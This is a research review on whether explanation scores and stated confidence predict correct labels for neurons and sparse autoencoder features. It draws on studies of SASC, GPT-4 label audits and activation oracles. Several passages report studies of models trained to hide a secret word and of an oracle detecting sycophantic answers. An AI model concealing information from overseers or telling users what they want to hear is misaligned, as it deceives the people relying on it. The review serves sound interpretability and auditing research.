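Testing whether a high explanation score marks a correct label requires comparing the score with another measure of correctness. Two teams did this in 2023. One found that higher-scoring labels were correct more often. The other looked only at labels with very high scores and found many errors and almost no relation between score and quality.

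### Synthetic features with known answers

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), a method that generates a label for a feature and a score for how reliable the label is.

SASC first runs the feature on every three-word sequence in a body of text. GPT-3 reads 30 sequences drawn at random from the 50 with the strongest responses and writes five candidate labels. For each candidate, it then writes ten sentences that fit the label and ten that don't. The score is

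(mean response to related sentences − mean response to unrelated sentences) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's responses to the original text. A score of 1 means that the related sentences raised the average response by one standard deviation. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

To test the method, the team built 54 synthetic features, each around a phrase such as "related to math". Another language model measured how close a text's meaning was to the phrase, and closer texts got higher feature values. The team judged by hand whether each label was essentially equivalent to the phrase. They accepted "defining or explaining something" for "definition", but not "language" for "ungrammatical".

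| Setting | Correct with SASC | Correct without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Text that suits the feature | 88% | 75% |
| Text from a randomly chosen dataset | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the feature's responses | 68% | 46% |

The gains of 13 to 22 points are good evidence that the score can pick the better of several labels for the same feature.

Choosing between labels of different features is harder, because some features are easier to describe than others. Singh and colleagues address this with a curve of cumulative accuracy, which rises with the score in all three settings. But each point on such a curve pools all the labels on one side of a score, which can hide ranges where accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups of labels, from lowest to highest score, have success rates of 40%, 70%, 60% and 90%. A reliability diagram would show the dip in the third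 group, because each of its points covers only labels with similar scores. A cumulative curve would rise throughout, whether each point pools a group with those below it (40%, 55%, 57%, 65%) or with those above it (65%, 73%, 75%, 90%).

The curve also has no diagonal marking perfect calibration, because a score in standard deviations isn't a probability. Labels with higher scores were right more often overall, but a user can't tell from the curve how likely a label with a score of 1.6 is to be correct.

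### An audit of GPT-4's best labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited labels that Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,700 of those labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, and the team drew 300 of these at random.

To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

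On average, precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50. About a third of the text that fit a label failed to activate its neuron, and the label missed half of the text that did activate it. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for labels paired with random neurons, so GPT-4's labels contained information about their neurons.

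Among 300 labels that scored at least 0.8, the correlation between score and F1 was −0.1 (95% interval about −0.21 to 0.01), so a higher score within this group was no reason to expect a better label.

The explanation score is a correlation, not a probability, and GPT-4's output included no confidence ratings, although Huang and colleagues call these "the most confident explanations". The mean F1 of 0.56 also doesn't show how many labels were correct, since it could come from 300 labels that are all half right or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. The audit is therefore evidence about how well the score ranks labels within a narrow range, but it can't show whether anyone's confidence was calibrated.

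The team also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model writes. In one task, they ran the model on prompts like "The year after 2023 is" but gave some neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. For each of several concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, the team compared neurons chosen by their explanation scores with neurons chosen at random. On most tasks, the two groups changed the answer about equally often. Neurons with number labels changed it more often than random ones, but far less often than neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words.

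This result is weak evidence that the labels misdescribe the inputs that activate the neurons, because the team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to control the answer. A neuron could therefore have a perfect label and still fail the test. The result is stronger evidence against using the scores to decide which neurons to edit.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of labels. Singh and colleagues included labels with any score, while the audit included only the top 0.6%. Correlations weaken when most of the range is cut off. If score and F1 were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 over all neurons, the correlation within the top 0.6% would be about 0.17. That is still above the interval around −0.1, so the selection alone probably doesn't explain the result. The overall relation may also be weak, or it may flatten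 out at high scores. We can't tell from the audit whether labels that score 0.8 are better than labels that score 0.3, because it includes no labels with scores that low.

The scores also miss different errors. For the invented neuron that fires on pets, SASC would test the label "dog" with sentences about dogs, which activate the neuron, and with unrelated sentences, which don't. "Dog" could therefore score as well as "pet", although it leaves out cats. GPT-4's score uses five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. Huang and colleagues point out that random excerpts rarely contain the text that would expose an overly broad label, so "animal" could also score as well as "pet". The audit's precision test catches this second error because it includes sentences about bears and monkeys.

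Finally, each synthetic feature has one correct label because the researchers built it from a phrase. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a short description exists. Many GPT-2 neurons have no such description. A label for one of these neurons can score high by describing its strongest pattern and still have low recall.

The audit is closer to real use because it examines a real network and the labels a user would keep after setting a high threshold. But the neurons it covers are harder to describe than most sparse autoencoder features, so its error rates may not apply to newer labels.

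### Text that should activate the feature but doesn't

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests whether a sparse autoencoder's features fire on new text that resembles their activating examples. GPT-4.1-mini received 15 such examples per feature and wrote ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini saw no label, so an inaccurate label couldn't lower the measured sensitivity. In early trials, adding a label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

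The main experiment covered 2,061 features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, and 1,347 of them had an explanation score of at least 0.9. Most of those 1,347 were reasonably sensitive, but 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was 0.24.

Human raters checked whether the failures were due to flaws in the generated texts. They compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. The failures therefore come mostly from the features. If the invented "stop" feature stayed inactive on half of all sentences with "don't stop" or "won't stop",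 for no visible reason, its label would be too broad even though nobody could write a better one.

These results are much milder than those of the 2023 audit, but the researchers had removed many difficult features. They sampled 10,000 features and kept only those with enough examples that still activated the feature when cut down to short excerpts. Low scores were unreliable too. Most features with high sensitivity and a low explanation score looked interpretable when the researchers read the examples, and they attributed the low scores mainly to noise.

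Some published labels fail more completely. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the public website Neuronpedia labels as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label didn't activate the feature, which responds instead to the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper promotes a competing explainer, so its example is a poor guide to how common such errors are, but it does show that a label can describe a plausible general pattern when the feature responds to a very specific one.

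A label can also be true without identifying its feature. If two features both fire on plural nouns, but on different ones, the label "plural nouns" may distinguish each feature's activating texts from random text. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a discrimination score, in which a language model uses the label to try to distinguish texts that activate only the labelled feature from texts that activate only a similar one. "Plural nouns" would score about 0.5, the level of chance, even if its ordinary detection score were high. With eight similar features and four texts for each, the discrimination score takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score.

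### High scores from random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control for any method meant to find learned concepts. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family and on copies with randomized weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. The random versions scored noticeably lower in small models, but in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

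The team also ran a control that replaced each word with new random noise every time it appeared. The features in this control had no consistent pattern to describe, and their scores fell almost to chance.

The high-scoring labels from random networks can still be correct. A random network processes the same word in a consistent way, and its features tended to fire on one or a few tokens, so a label like "the word 'stop'" can be accurate. But the experiment shows that a high average score isn't enough to infer that the network has learned the concept in the label. Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion in the same way, and don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

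In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they kept the decoder directions close to their random starting values during training. The labels for this autoencoder's features had a mean detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained autoencoder. The test used 200 features per autoencoder, with 50 activating and 50 random excerpts per feature.

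A harsher version kept the encoder fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7. The score is therefore sensitive to some kinds of randomness, but it barely depends on whether the directions are learned. As with random networks, the labels may still accurately describe when the features fire.

In vision models, comparing features with human annotations distinguishes trained from untrained autoencoders more reliably. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features to attributes that people had marked in images, such as a bird's striped belly. They then made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Of the measures they compared,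 only these two consistently gave trained autoencoders better results than untrained ones. The two measures usually agreed, but larger autoencoders tended to match the annotations better and respond worse to the targeted changes. A feature that responds to something that often appears alongside an attribute can match the annotations but fail when only the attribute changes.

### Scores that don't depend on the label

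Another control tests whether the score depends on the label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. The software that built the tests had highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in the non-activating excerpts and 1.9 in the activating ones. Chen wrote a rule that counts the highlights and ignores the label. Given the number of highlights in the non-activating excerpts, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of excerpt. A version that wasn't given this number reached 0.905. The language models that had read the labels reached 0.838.

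Chen found a similar problem in the data behind the 2023 audit. For each neuron, the file lists the five most strongly activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five excerpts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

None of this proves that the scorers exploited the clues. GPT-4 never saw the order of the file, and when Chen evened out the highlights in the fuzzing tests, the accuracy of one scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. But a fuzzing accuracy of 0.84 is not strong support for a label, because a rule can get 0.97 without reading the label.

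A shuffled label gives a more useful baseline. Chen cut new excerpts at random positions to remove the clue about where the activation falls, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activations of 49 features. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so these scores clearly depended on the labels. But this control only catches labels that have little to do with their feature. For example, "The word 'stop'" would easily score higher than a shuffled label about web addresses, even though it leaves out the "don't".

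The ranking of features was more stable than the level of the scores. Jev's average correlation was 0.478 on the stored excerpts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. Chen concludes that the score levels are weak evidence about the labels, but leaves open whether published rankings are wrong. A ranking that stays similar on new excerpts could still reflect something other than correctness, such as how often a feature's words appear.

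### Averages and individual errors

A score that compares whole collections well can still be poor at finding the errors inside them. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from image classification. The paper's system explains an image by choosing among rules written by experts, such as "fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs" for a bumble bee. Its confidence in a rule is that rule's share of the total support for all candidate rules. No language model writes the explanations, so the study applies to feature labels only by analogy.

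The team ran the system with 12 pretrained vision networks. Networks with higher average confidence also chose the right rule more often, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on synthetic images and 0.64 on photographs of bees. The researchers also made nine versions of each network for the synthetic task by varying the amount of training data. Across the versions of a single network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.93, depending on the network.

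All these figures compare averages over hundreds of images, so even the comparison within one network doesn't show whether the system was less confident on the images it got wrong. Suppose network A gives every rule a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 out of 100 images right, while network B always gives 0.6 and gets 60 out of 100 right. Average confidence predicts average accuracy perfectly, and both networks are perfectly calibrated. But within each network the AUROC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Pooling all 200 images raises the AUROC to 0.70, but only because confidence differs between the two networks.

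Average confidence can also mislead. On the bee photographs, one network had a mean confidence of 0.967 and chose the right rule for 85.8% of the images, while another had a mean confidence of 0.770 and chose the right rule for 87.8%. Mirhaji and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and they warn against using an unvalidated confidence threshold. Their bee results are also flawed because all 600 test images were among those used to estimate part of the system's error rates.

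Pooling feature labels from different layers can have the same effect. If one layer has simple features with accurate labels and another has complicated features with poor ones, the scores may separate the layers without identifying the bad labels in either. To check for this, researchers need to compare each label's score with a separate judgement of its correctness, within each layer. The correlations of −0.1 and 0.24 are based on individual labels or features, so they are more relevant to choosing a label than any comparison of average scores.

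An average score also doesn't show which labels are poor. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that most evaluations weight every feature equally, although a few features account for much of the activation. In hundreds of sparse autoencoders, they found that the features that contributed most were systematically less interpretable than the rest. People who trace a model's behaviour to its most active features may therefore be relying on worse labels than the average score suggests.

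## Does a confidence stated by the model predict a correct answer?

A researcher has to test a label to get an explanation score. Asking the explainer how sure it is would take much less work, because the model only has to add a number to its label. Torrielli and colleagues conducted the closest direct study of whether such a number predicts success. They tested activation oracles, whose developers had already named missing calibration as a main limitation.

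### The secret-word test

The test is the secret-word task, which uses 20 models that each hide one word, such as "moon" or "ship". For each sample, the researchers send one model a short message, such as "Hint me". They then give the oracle the model's activations at the last ten tokens and ask it a question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" With 20 words, 100 messages and three questions, each method gets 6,000 samples per oracle.

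A simple rule grades the answers, so the task needs no scorer. An answer is correct if the first of the 20 words to appear in the output is the secret word. An output with none of the 20 words counts as wrong. In a test of feature labels, a model or a person has to judge each label, so the results mix the judge's mistakes with the explainer's.

The team tested four oracles, built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. The oracles were right in 22% to 43% of the samples when they wrote their answers freely, which left plenty of right and wrong answers to compare. The team chose not to use a similar task, guessing a user's gender, because the oracle almost always gets it right.

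Some words were much easier to find than others. The Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" in 83% of its samples but "rock" in only 12%, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle never found "wave" or "song". The 6,000 samples are therefore far from independent. But when the team redrew the words at random 1,000 times, the main comparisons between methods had the same result in at least 98% of the draws.

### Five ways to get a confidence

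The first two methods measure confidence as the token probability of the answer word and as the share of 20 samples that give that answer. If the oracle writes "moon" with a probability of 0.3, and 9 of the 20 samples are "moon", the confidences are 0.3 and 0.45, respectively.

The third method is the simplest form of stated confidence. After the oracle answers, the researchers ask how confident it is on a scale of 0 to 100 and divide its number by 100.

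In the fourth method, the researchers ask the oracle for one of five replies: "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". This time they compute the oracle's probability for each reply rather than having it write one. They then rescale the five probabilities to add up to 1 and use the probability of "very high" as the confidence.

The fifth method does the same with the answer itself. The researchers compute the probability of each of the 20 candidate words and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. The most probable word is the answer, and its rescaled probability is the confidence. This method requires the list of candidates. The other four don't in principle, although the grading rule also uses the list to pick the answer word out of the oracle's text.

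Each cell in this table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC, in that order:

| Confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.414 / 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.234 / 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.217 / 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.433 / 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement of 20 samples | 0.402 / 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.225 / 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.219 / 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.429 / 0.134 / 0.887 |
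| Written number | 0.414 / 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.234 / 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.217 / 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.433 / 0.562 / 0.531 |
| Five fixed replies | 0.414 / 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.232 / 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.217 / 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.433 / 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Listed candidates | 0.646 / 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.533 / 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.590 / 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.550 / 0.131 / 0.959 |

The written number has the highest ECE and the lowest AUROC on every oracle. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" for almost every sample, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and its ECE equals its error rate. On Qwen3.6-27B, wrong answers had a slight tendency to get higher numbers than right ones, so keeping the answers with the highest numbers would be slightly worse than picking at random.

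In the reliability diagrams, the oracle's stated confidence appears as one or two points near 1, at the height of the oracle's overall accuracy. Agreement between sampled answers follows the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, once the team tuned the randomness of the sampling. The answer probability is too low for the two Qwen oracles, as the team expected.

The methods also differ in how well they identify answers to trust. When the model chose from listed candidates, at least 90% of the most confident half of its answers were correct on every oracle. Keeping only the most confident answers didn't raise accuracy when the model wrote its confidence as a number.

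Agreement is the safest choice when there is no candidate list and no answers are known to be right. Its worst ECE, 0.177, is lower than the worst ECE of the other three free-text methods. It requires 20 sampled answers instead of one, although ten gave most of the benefit.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, used the same signal as a filter. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of cases passed, so the filter discarded roughly three fifths of the right answers.

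Agreement can be a poor sign of correctness when an oracle makes the same mistake every time. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), an oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems from another model's activations. It gave "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. An oracle that always gives the same few numbers could show high agreement even if its answers are unrelated to the activations.

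Torrielli and colleagues also tried three measures specific to oracles. For one, they added the activations at five strengths, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal level, and counted how often the answer stayed the same. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. All three measures were less useful than tuned agreement.

### Why the written number fails

On Qwen3-8B, the AUROC is 0.52 for the written number and 0.81 for the five fixed replies, although both are responses to the same question about almost exactly the same answers. The oracle's output probabilities therefore contain information about whether an answer is correct that is lost when the oracle writes a number.

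The loss happens because the oracle writes the most probable of the five fixed replies, which is "very high" for nearly every sample. For example, if "very high" has a probability of 0.9 after a right answer and 0.6 after a wrong one, the oracle writes "very high" both times, but the probabilities still rank the right answer above the wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the high ratings come from a tendency of chat models to state high confidence whether or not they are right, and that the oracle does this whatever activations it receives.

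Bauer and colleagues found a similar loss with yes-or-no questions. In one test, an oracle had to detect whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. It usually answered "No", so its accuracy was 0.50. But when the team compared the scores the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. This AUROC measures how well the scores separate cases where the true answer is yes from cases where it is no, rather than confidence in the answer. Here too, the written reply left out most of the information in the probabilities.

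The probability an oracle assigns to the reply "very high" does not reliably match the probability that its answer is correct. It was well calibrated on the two 27-billion-parameter oracles, but on Qwen3-8B its Brier score was 0.387, worse than the 0.243 that a constant equal to the oracle's accuracy would have scored. The calibration also depends on how the five possible replies are converted into a number. On Qwen3.6-27B, a weighted average that counts "very low" as 0.1 and "very high" as 0.9 gave a slightly better AUROC (0.819 instead of 0.778) but raised the ECE from 0.069 to 0.329. The good calibration on two oracles may therefore be partly luck, and it would be risky to expect it on a fifth oracle.

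### How a model produces a stated confidence

Stated confidence predicts correctness better in some ordinary language models. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B, the base model of one of the four oracles, on trivia questions. The model rated its confidence by choosing from a list of classes. The ratings were moderately useful, with an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

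The evidence suggests that the model forms its confidence rating along with the answer and retrieves it later, rather than forming it only when the prompt asks for one. The model's activations at the line break right after the answer encode its confidence, before the request for a rating appears in the text.

In one experiment, the researchers took the activations at this line break after a low-confidence answer and put them at the same line break after a high-confidence answer. The rating fell, although the question and the answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence answers had a much smaller effect.

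Another experiment prevented the position where the model writes its rating from using certain earlier parts of the text. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, while blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. This worked only with a short prompt. With a longer one, the information probably reached the rating through other tokens in between.

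The model's stated confidence also reflects more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

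These results make the oracles' failure harder to explain. Gemma 3 27B gave useful ratings on trivia, but the oracle built on it had an AUROC of only 0.53. This seems to conflict with Torrielli and colleagues' conclusion that oracles behave like ordinary models, in which a written number gives no useful signal. The number format is probably not the main reason, since Gemma's AUROC was still 0.68 when it wrote a digit from 0 to 9. The oracle has had extra training, receives another model's activations and does a much stranger task. Any of these could weaken the link between confidence and correctness, and neither study separates their effects.

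### Why a list of candidates helps

When an oracle's free-text answer was wrong, it almost never named one of the other 19 words. It wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question. In 32% to 48% of these samples, depending on the oracle, the secret word was still the most probable of the 20 candidates, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Even when none of the 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, ranking the candidates by probability still identified it about a quarter of the time.

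This happens because all possible outputs share the same total probability. Suppose an oracle gives a probability of 0.6 to "secret", which is not a candidate, 0.1 to the candidate "moon", and 0.1 to the other 19 candidates combined. The oracle will write "secret". If only the candidates count, "moon" has half of their combined probability and easily ranks first.

Jakkli and colleagues had found weak evidence of this effect. Their oracle got 66% of four-option questions right, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the text. But they asked only 15 questions, so the 95% interval for the oracle's accuracy runs from about 42% to 85%. The 6,000 samples per oracle are much stronger evidence.

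The high AUROC of the listed candidates may come partly from easier cases rather than better confidence. The method also finds more right answers, so its confidence and the written number apply to different sets of answers. If the right answer isn't on the list, the method still divides all the probability among wrong ones.

This last problem would be serious for feature labels. For the invented "stop" feature, a researcher could list "the word 'stop'", "'stop' after 'don't'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", and compare their probabilities. But someone must already have thought of the right label, and an auditor looking for unknown behaviour usually has no such list.

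### Graders with a better calibrated rating

When language models grade students' work, the ranking of the methods is almost reversed. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a question, a student's answer and one item from a marking scheme, and asked whether the answer satisfied the item. A model was correct if its decision matched the reference grade. This task is more like a scorer's than an explainer's, since a scorer decides whether an excerpt fits a label.

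The team compared a confidence rating from 1 to 10, agreement among five samples, and the probability of the yes-or-no verdict. The AUROC column gives the range of averages over three datasets and two groups of models, small and large:

| Confidence | Average ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | 0.166 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.229 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Verdict probability | 0.235 | 0.56 to 0.66 |

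The stated rating is the best calibrated of the three, but mostly because its typical value is closer to the graders' typical accuracy. All five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases, so average agreement was about 0.97, but the graders were right in only about 74% of cases. This 23-point gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE for sample agreement. The best-calibrated grader, GPT-OSS-120B, mostly gave ratings between 0.7 and 0.9 and was right 74% to 79% of the time, so its average ECE was 0.10.

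A stated confidence of 0.9 overstates accuracy by 0.15 for a grader that is right three times out of four, but would overstate it by 0.65 for an oracle that is right one time in four. The graders' lower expected calibration error (ECE) could therefore come from their higher accuracy, so it is weak evidence that they are better at judging their own answers.

The AUROC is better evidence, and it shows a real but small signal. In the larger models, the verdict probability ranked answers better than the stated rating on two of the three datasets. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also measured what share of grades a school could accept automatically with an error rate of at most 10%. With the larger models' stated ratings, the share was 31% on one dataset, 17% on another and 4% on the third. These shares were higher than with the other two methods, but a person would still have to check most of the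 grades.

### Confidence and useful explanations

A confidence could also predict kinds of success other than a right answer. A feature label is an explanation, and most tests of labels measure whether it helps someone predict the feature's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to language models that explain their own decisions.

Eighteen models read short descriptions and made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model explained its decision and rated its confidence as High, Medium or Low. Five predictor models then guessed, with and without the explanation, what the same model would decide about a similar case. In most of the datasets, the similar case differed in at most two details. If the explanation describes how the model really decides, it should improve the guesses.

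| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain in points | Model's own decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 161,265 | 67.4% | 79.4% | 11.9 | 57.3% |
| Medium | 229,999 | 68.6% | 78.8% | 10.2 | 58.1% |
| Low | 7,862 | 59.4% | 63.9% | 4.5 | 67.8% |

The stated confidence didn't predict whether the decision was right. If anything, decisions with Low confidence were right more often. But explanations with higher confidence were more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

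The overall difference between High and Medium is small. The figures for Low are hard to interpret because only 2% of the predictions involved a Low rating, and most of these probably came from the smallest models, whose explanations helped relatively little at every confidence level. Comparisons within one model are more convincing. In all eight proprietary models, explanations with High confidence helped more than those with Medium. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was 16.8 points with High and 8.9 with Medium. The ten open models were less consistent. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was larger with Medium (11.7 points) than with High (9.2).

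The subject of the question could also explain part of the link. Explanations delivered 43% of the possible improvement on questions about diabetes, but 6% on moral dilemmas. If a model gives High ratings more often on diabetes, its confidence will appear to track the quality of its explanations even if the two are unrelated within each subject. The published breakdown by confidence is split by model but not by subject.

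This is the most encouraging result for feature labels, because its measure of success is close to an explanation score. The main difference is that these models were explaining their own decisions. Their explanations helped the predictors more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, so they seem to have some information about themselves that other models lack. An explainer that labels a feature in another network doesn't have this advantage, because it has only the excerpts and any other data in its prompt.

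### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have grouped sparse autoencoder labels by the explainer's stated confidence and compared the groups' success rates, though several projects have done something close to this.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) has GPT-5-mini write a label and then rate the feature from 0 (it has one clear meaning) to 2 (it seems to respond to several unrelated things). The rating describes the feature, so it could be accurate even when the label is wrong. For example, an explainer could correctly give the invented "stop" feature a 0 and still mislabel it "the word 'stop'".

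Other projects don't have the model state its confidence. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* instructs the explainer to be specific and not to hedge, so labels for vague patterns probably sound as certain as labels for clear ones. *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent to write labels and compares them with Neuronpedia's, partly by how well they predict activations on new text. This comparison can show which system writes better labels, but not whether either system can identify its own incorrect labels.

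In biology, researchers can compare features with existing knowledge. *RumiFold* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on a protein-folding model and labels their features by matching them to annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database. In one autoencoder, 13.7% of the features matched an annotation closely enough to get a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained control. A fixed rule assigns these labels, so no explainer states a confidence. But if a language model labeled the features and rated its own labels, researchers could check those labels against the same annotations.

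*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. GPT-4 sorted features into five broad types, such as semantic and syntactic, and two graduate students who checked 500 features per layer disagreed with it on 14% of them. Repeating the analysis with a confidence threshold gave the same overall pattern. This suggests that the main result didn't depend on low-confidence classifications, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was right more often when its confidence was high. A broad type is also much easier to get right than a full label.

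The oracle study is the best available evidence until someone runs a direct test, although a one-word answer is only roughly analogous to a label. An explainer may be better able to judge its label than an oracle is to judge its answer, because the explainer works from readable excerpts rather than injected activations. The bias towards high ratings seems more likely to carry over to explainers, because both the oracles and the graders show it. An explainer's "90%" is therefore probably too high, but it is unknown whether the labels it rates at 90% are right more often than those it rates at 70%.

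Zhuo and colleagues already have High, Medium and Low confidence ratings from GPT-5.5 for their labels, so a direct test would only require scoring a random sample from each group on new text. If 70% of the High labels and 60% of the Medium ones were correct, about 350 labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the labels were independent.

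## How does class balance change the answer?

A researcher testing whether confident labels succeed more often has to choose which texts to score the labels on and which labels to include. Each choice sets a base rate, the share of positive cases. Among the texts, the positive cases are those that activate the feature. Researchers usually make them half of the set, although most features fire far less often. Among the labels, the positive cases are the correct ones, and their share depends on the features, the explainer and the cutoff for success. Changing either base rate can make the same label, or the same confidence, look much better or much worse.

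### The share of activating texts

Standard tests of a feature label use equal numbers of active and inactive examples. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) has Llama 3.1 judge 50 activating and 50 random non-activating excerpts for each feature. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which studies features that take one value per passage, gives the scorer four active passages and four inactive ones.

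Ordinary text is rarely so balanced. Quirke and colleagues note that firing rates differ between features by many orders of magnitude. In one layer of a small model, no feature with ordinary graded activations fired on more than 10% of the data. The base rate also depends on excerpt length. If tokens were independent, a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would fire somewhere in 3% of 32-token excerpts and 23% of 256-token excerpts. Real activations tend to cluster, which would lower both figures.

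Suppose a scorer, using some label, flags 90% of the texts that activate the feature and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For 100,000 texts, the results would be:

| Share of texts that activate the feature | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.950 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.950 |

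The label and the scorer are the same in every row. On the balanced set, a flagged text almost always activates the feature, but at a base rate of 0.1%, more than 98% of flagged texts don't activate it. Accuracy rises slightly despite this, but a scorer that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.99 in the second row and 0.999 in the third.

Quirke and colleagues report F1 because accuracy can mislead when a feature is mostly inactive. But they compute F1 on the balanced sets, where the invented scorer gets 0.923 instead of 0.263. They also report an average F1 that gives more weight to features that fire often. Features restricted to the values 0 and 1 had better labels than ordinary features in the plain average but slightly worse ones in the weighted average, because some of the restricted features fired very often and made little sense. The weighting changes how much each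 feature counts in the average, but each feature is still tested on a balanced set rather than the natural mix of texts.

### Correcting for a different base rate

The scorer's probabilities change with the base rate too. The correction is easiest to see in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text activates the feature, given the scorer's output, are

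The odds that a text activates the feature, given this output, are (share of activating texts / share of other texts) × (frequency of this output on activating texts / frequency of this output on other texts).

Only the first fraction depends on the balance of the set. To move from a base rate π to a new base rate π′, we therefore replace that fraction and keep the other:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

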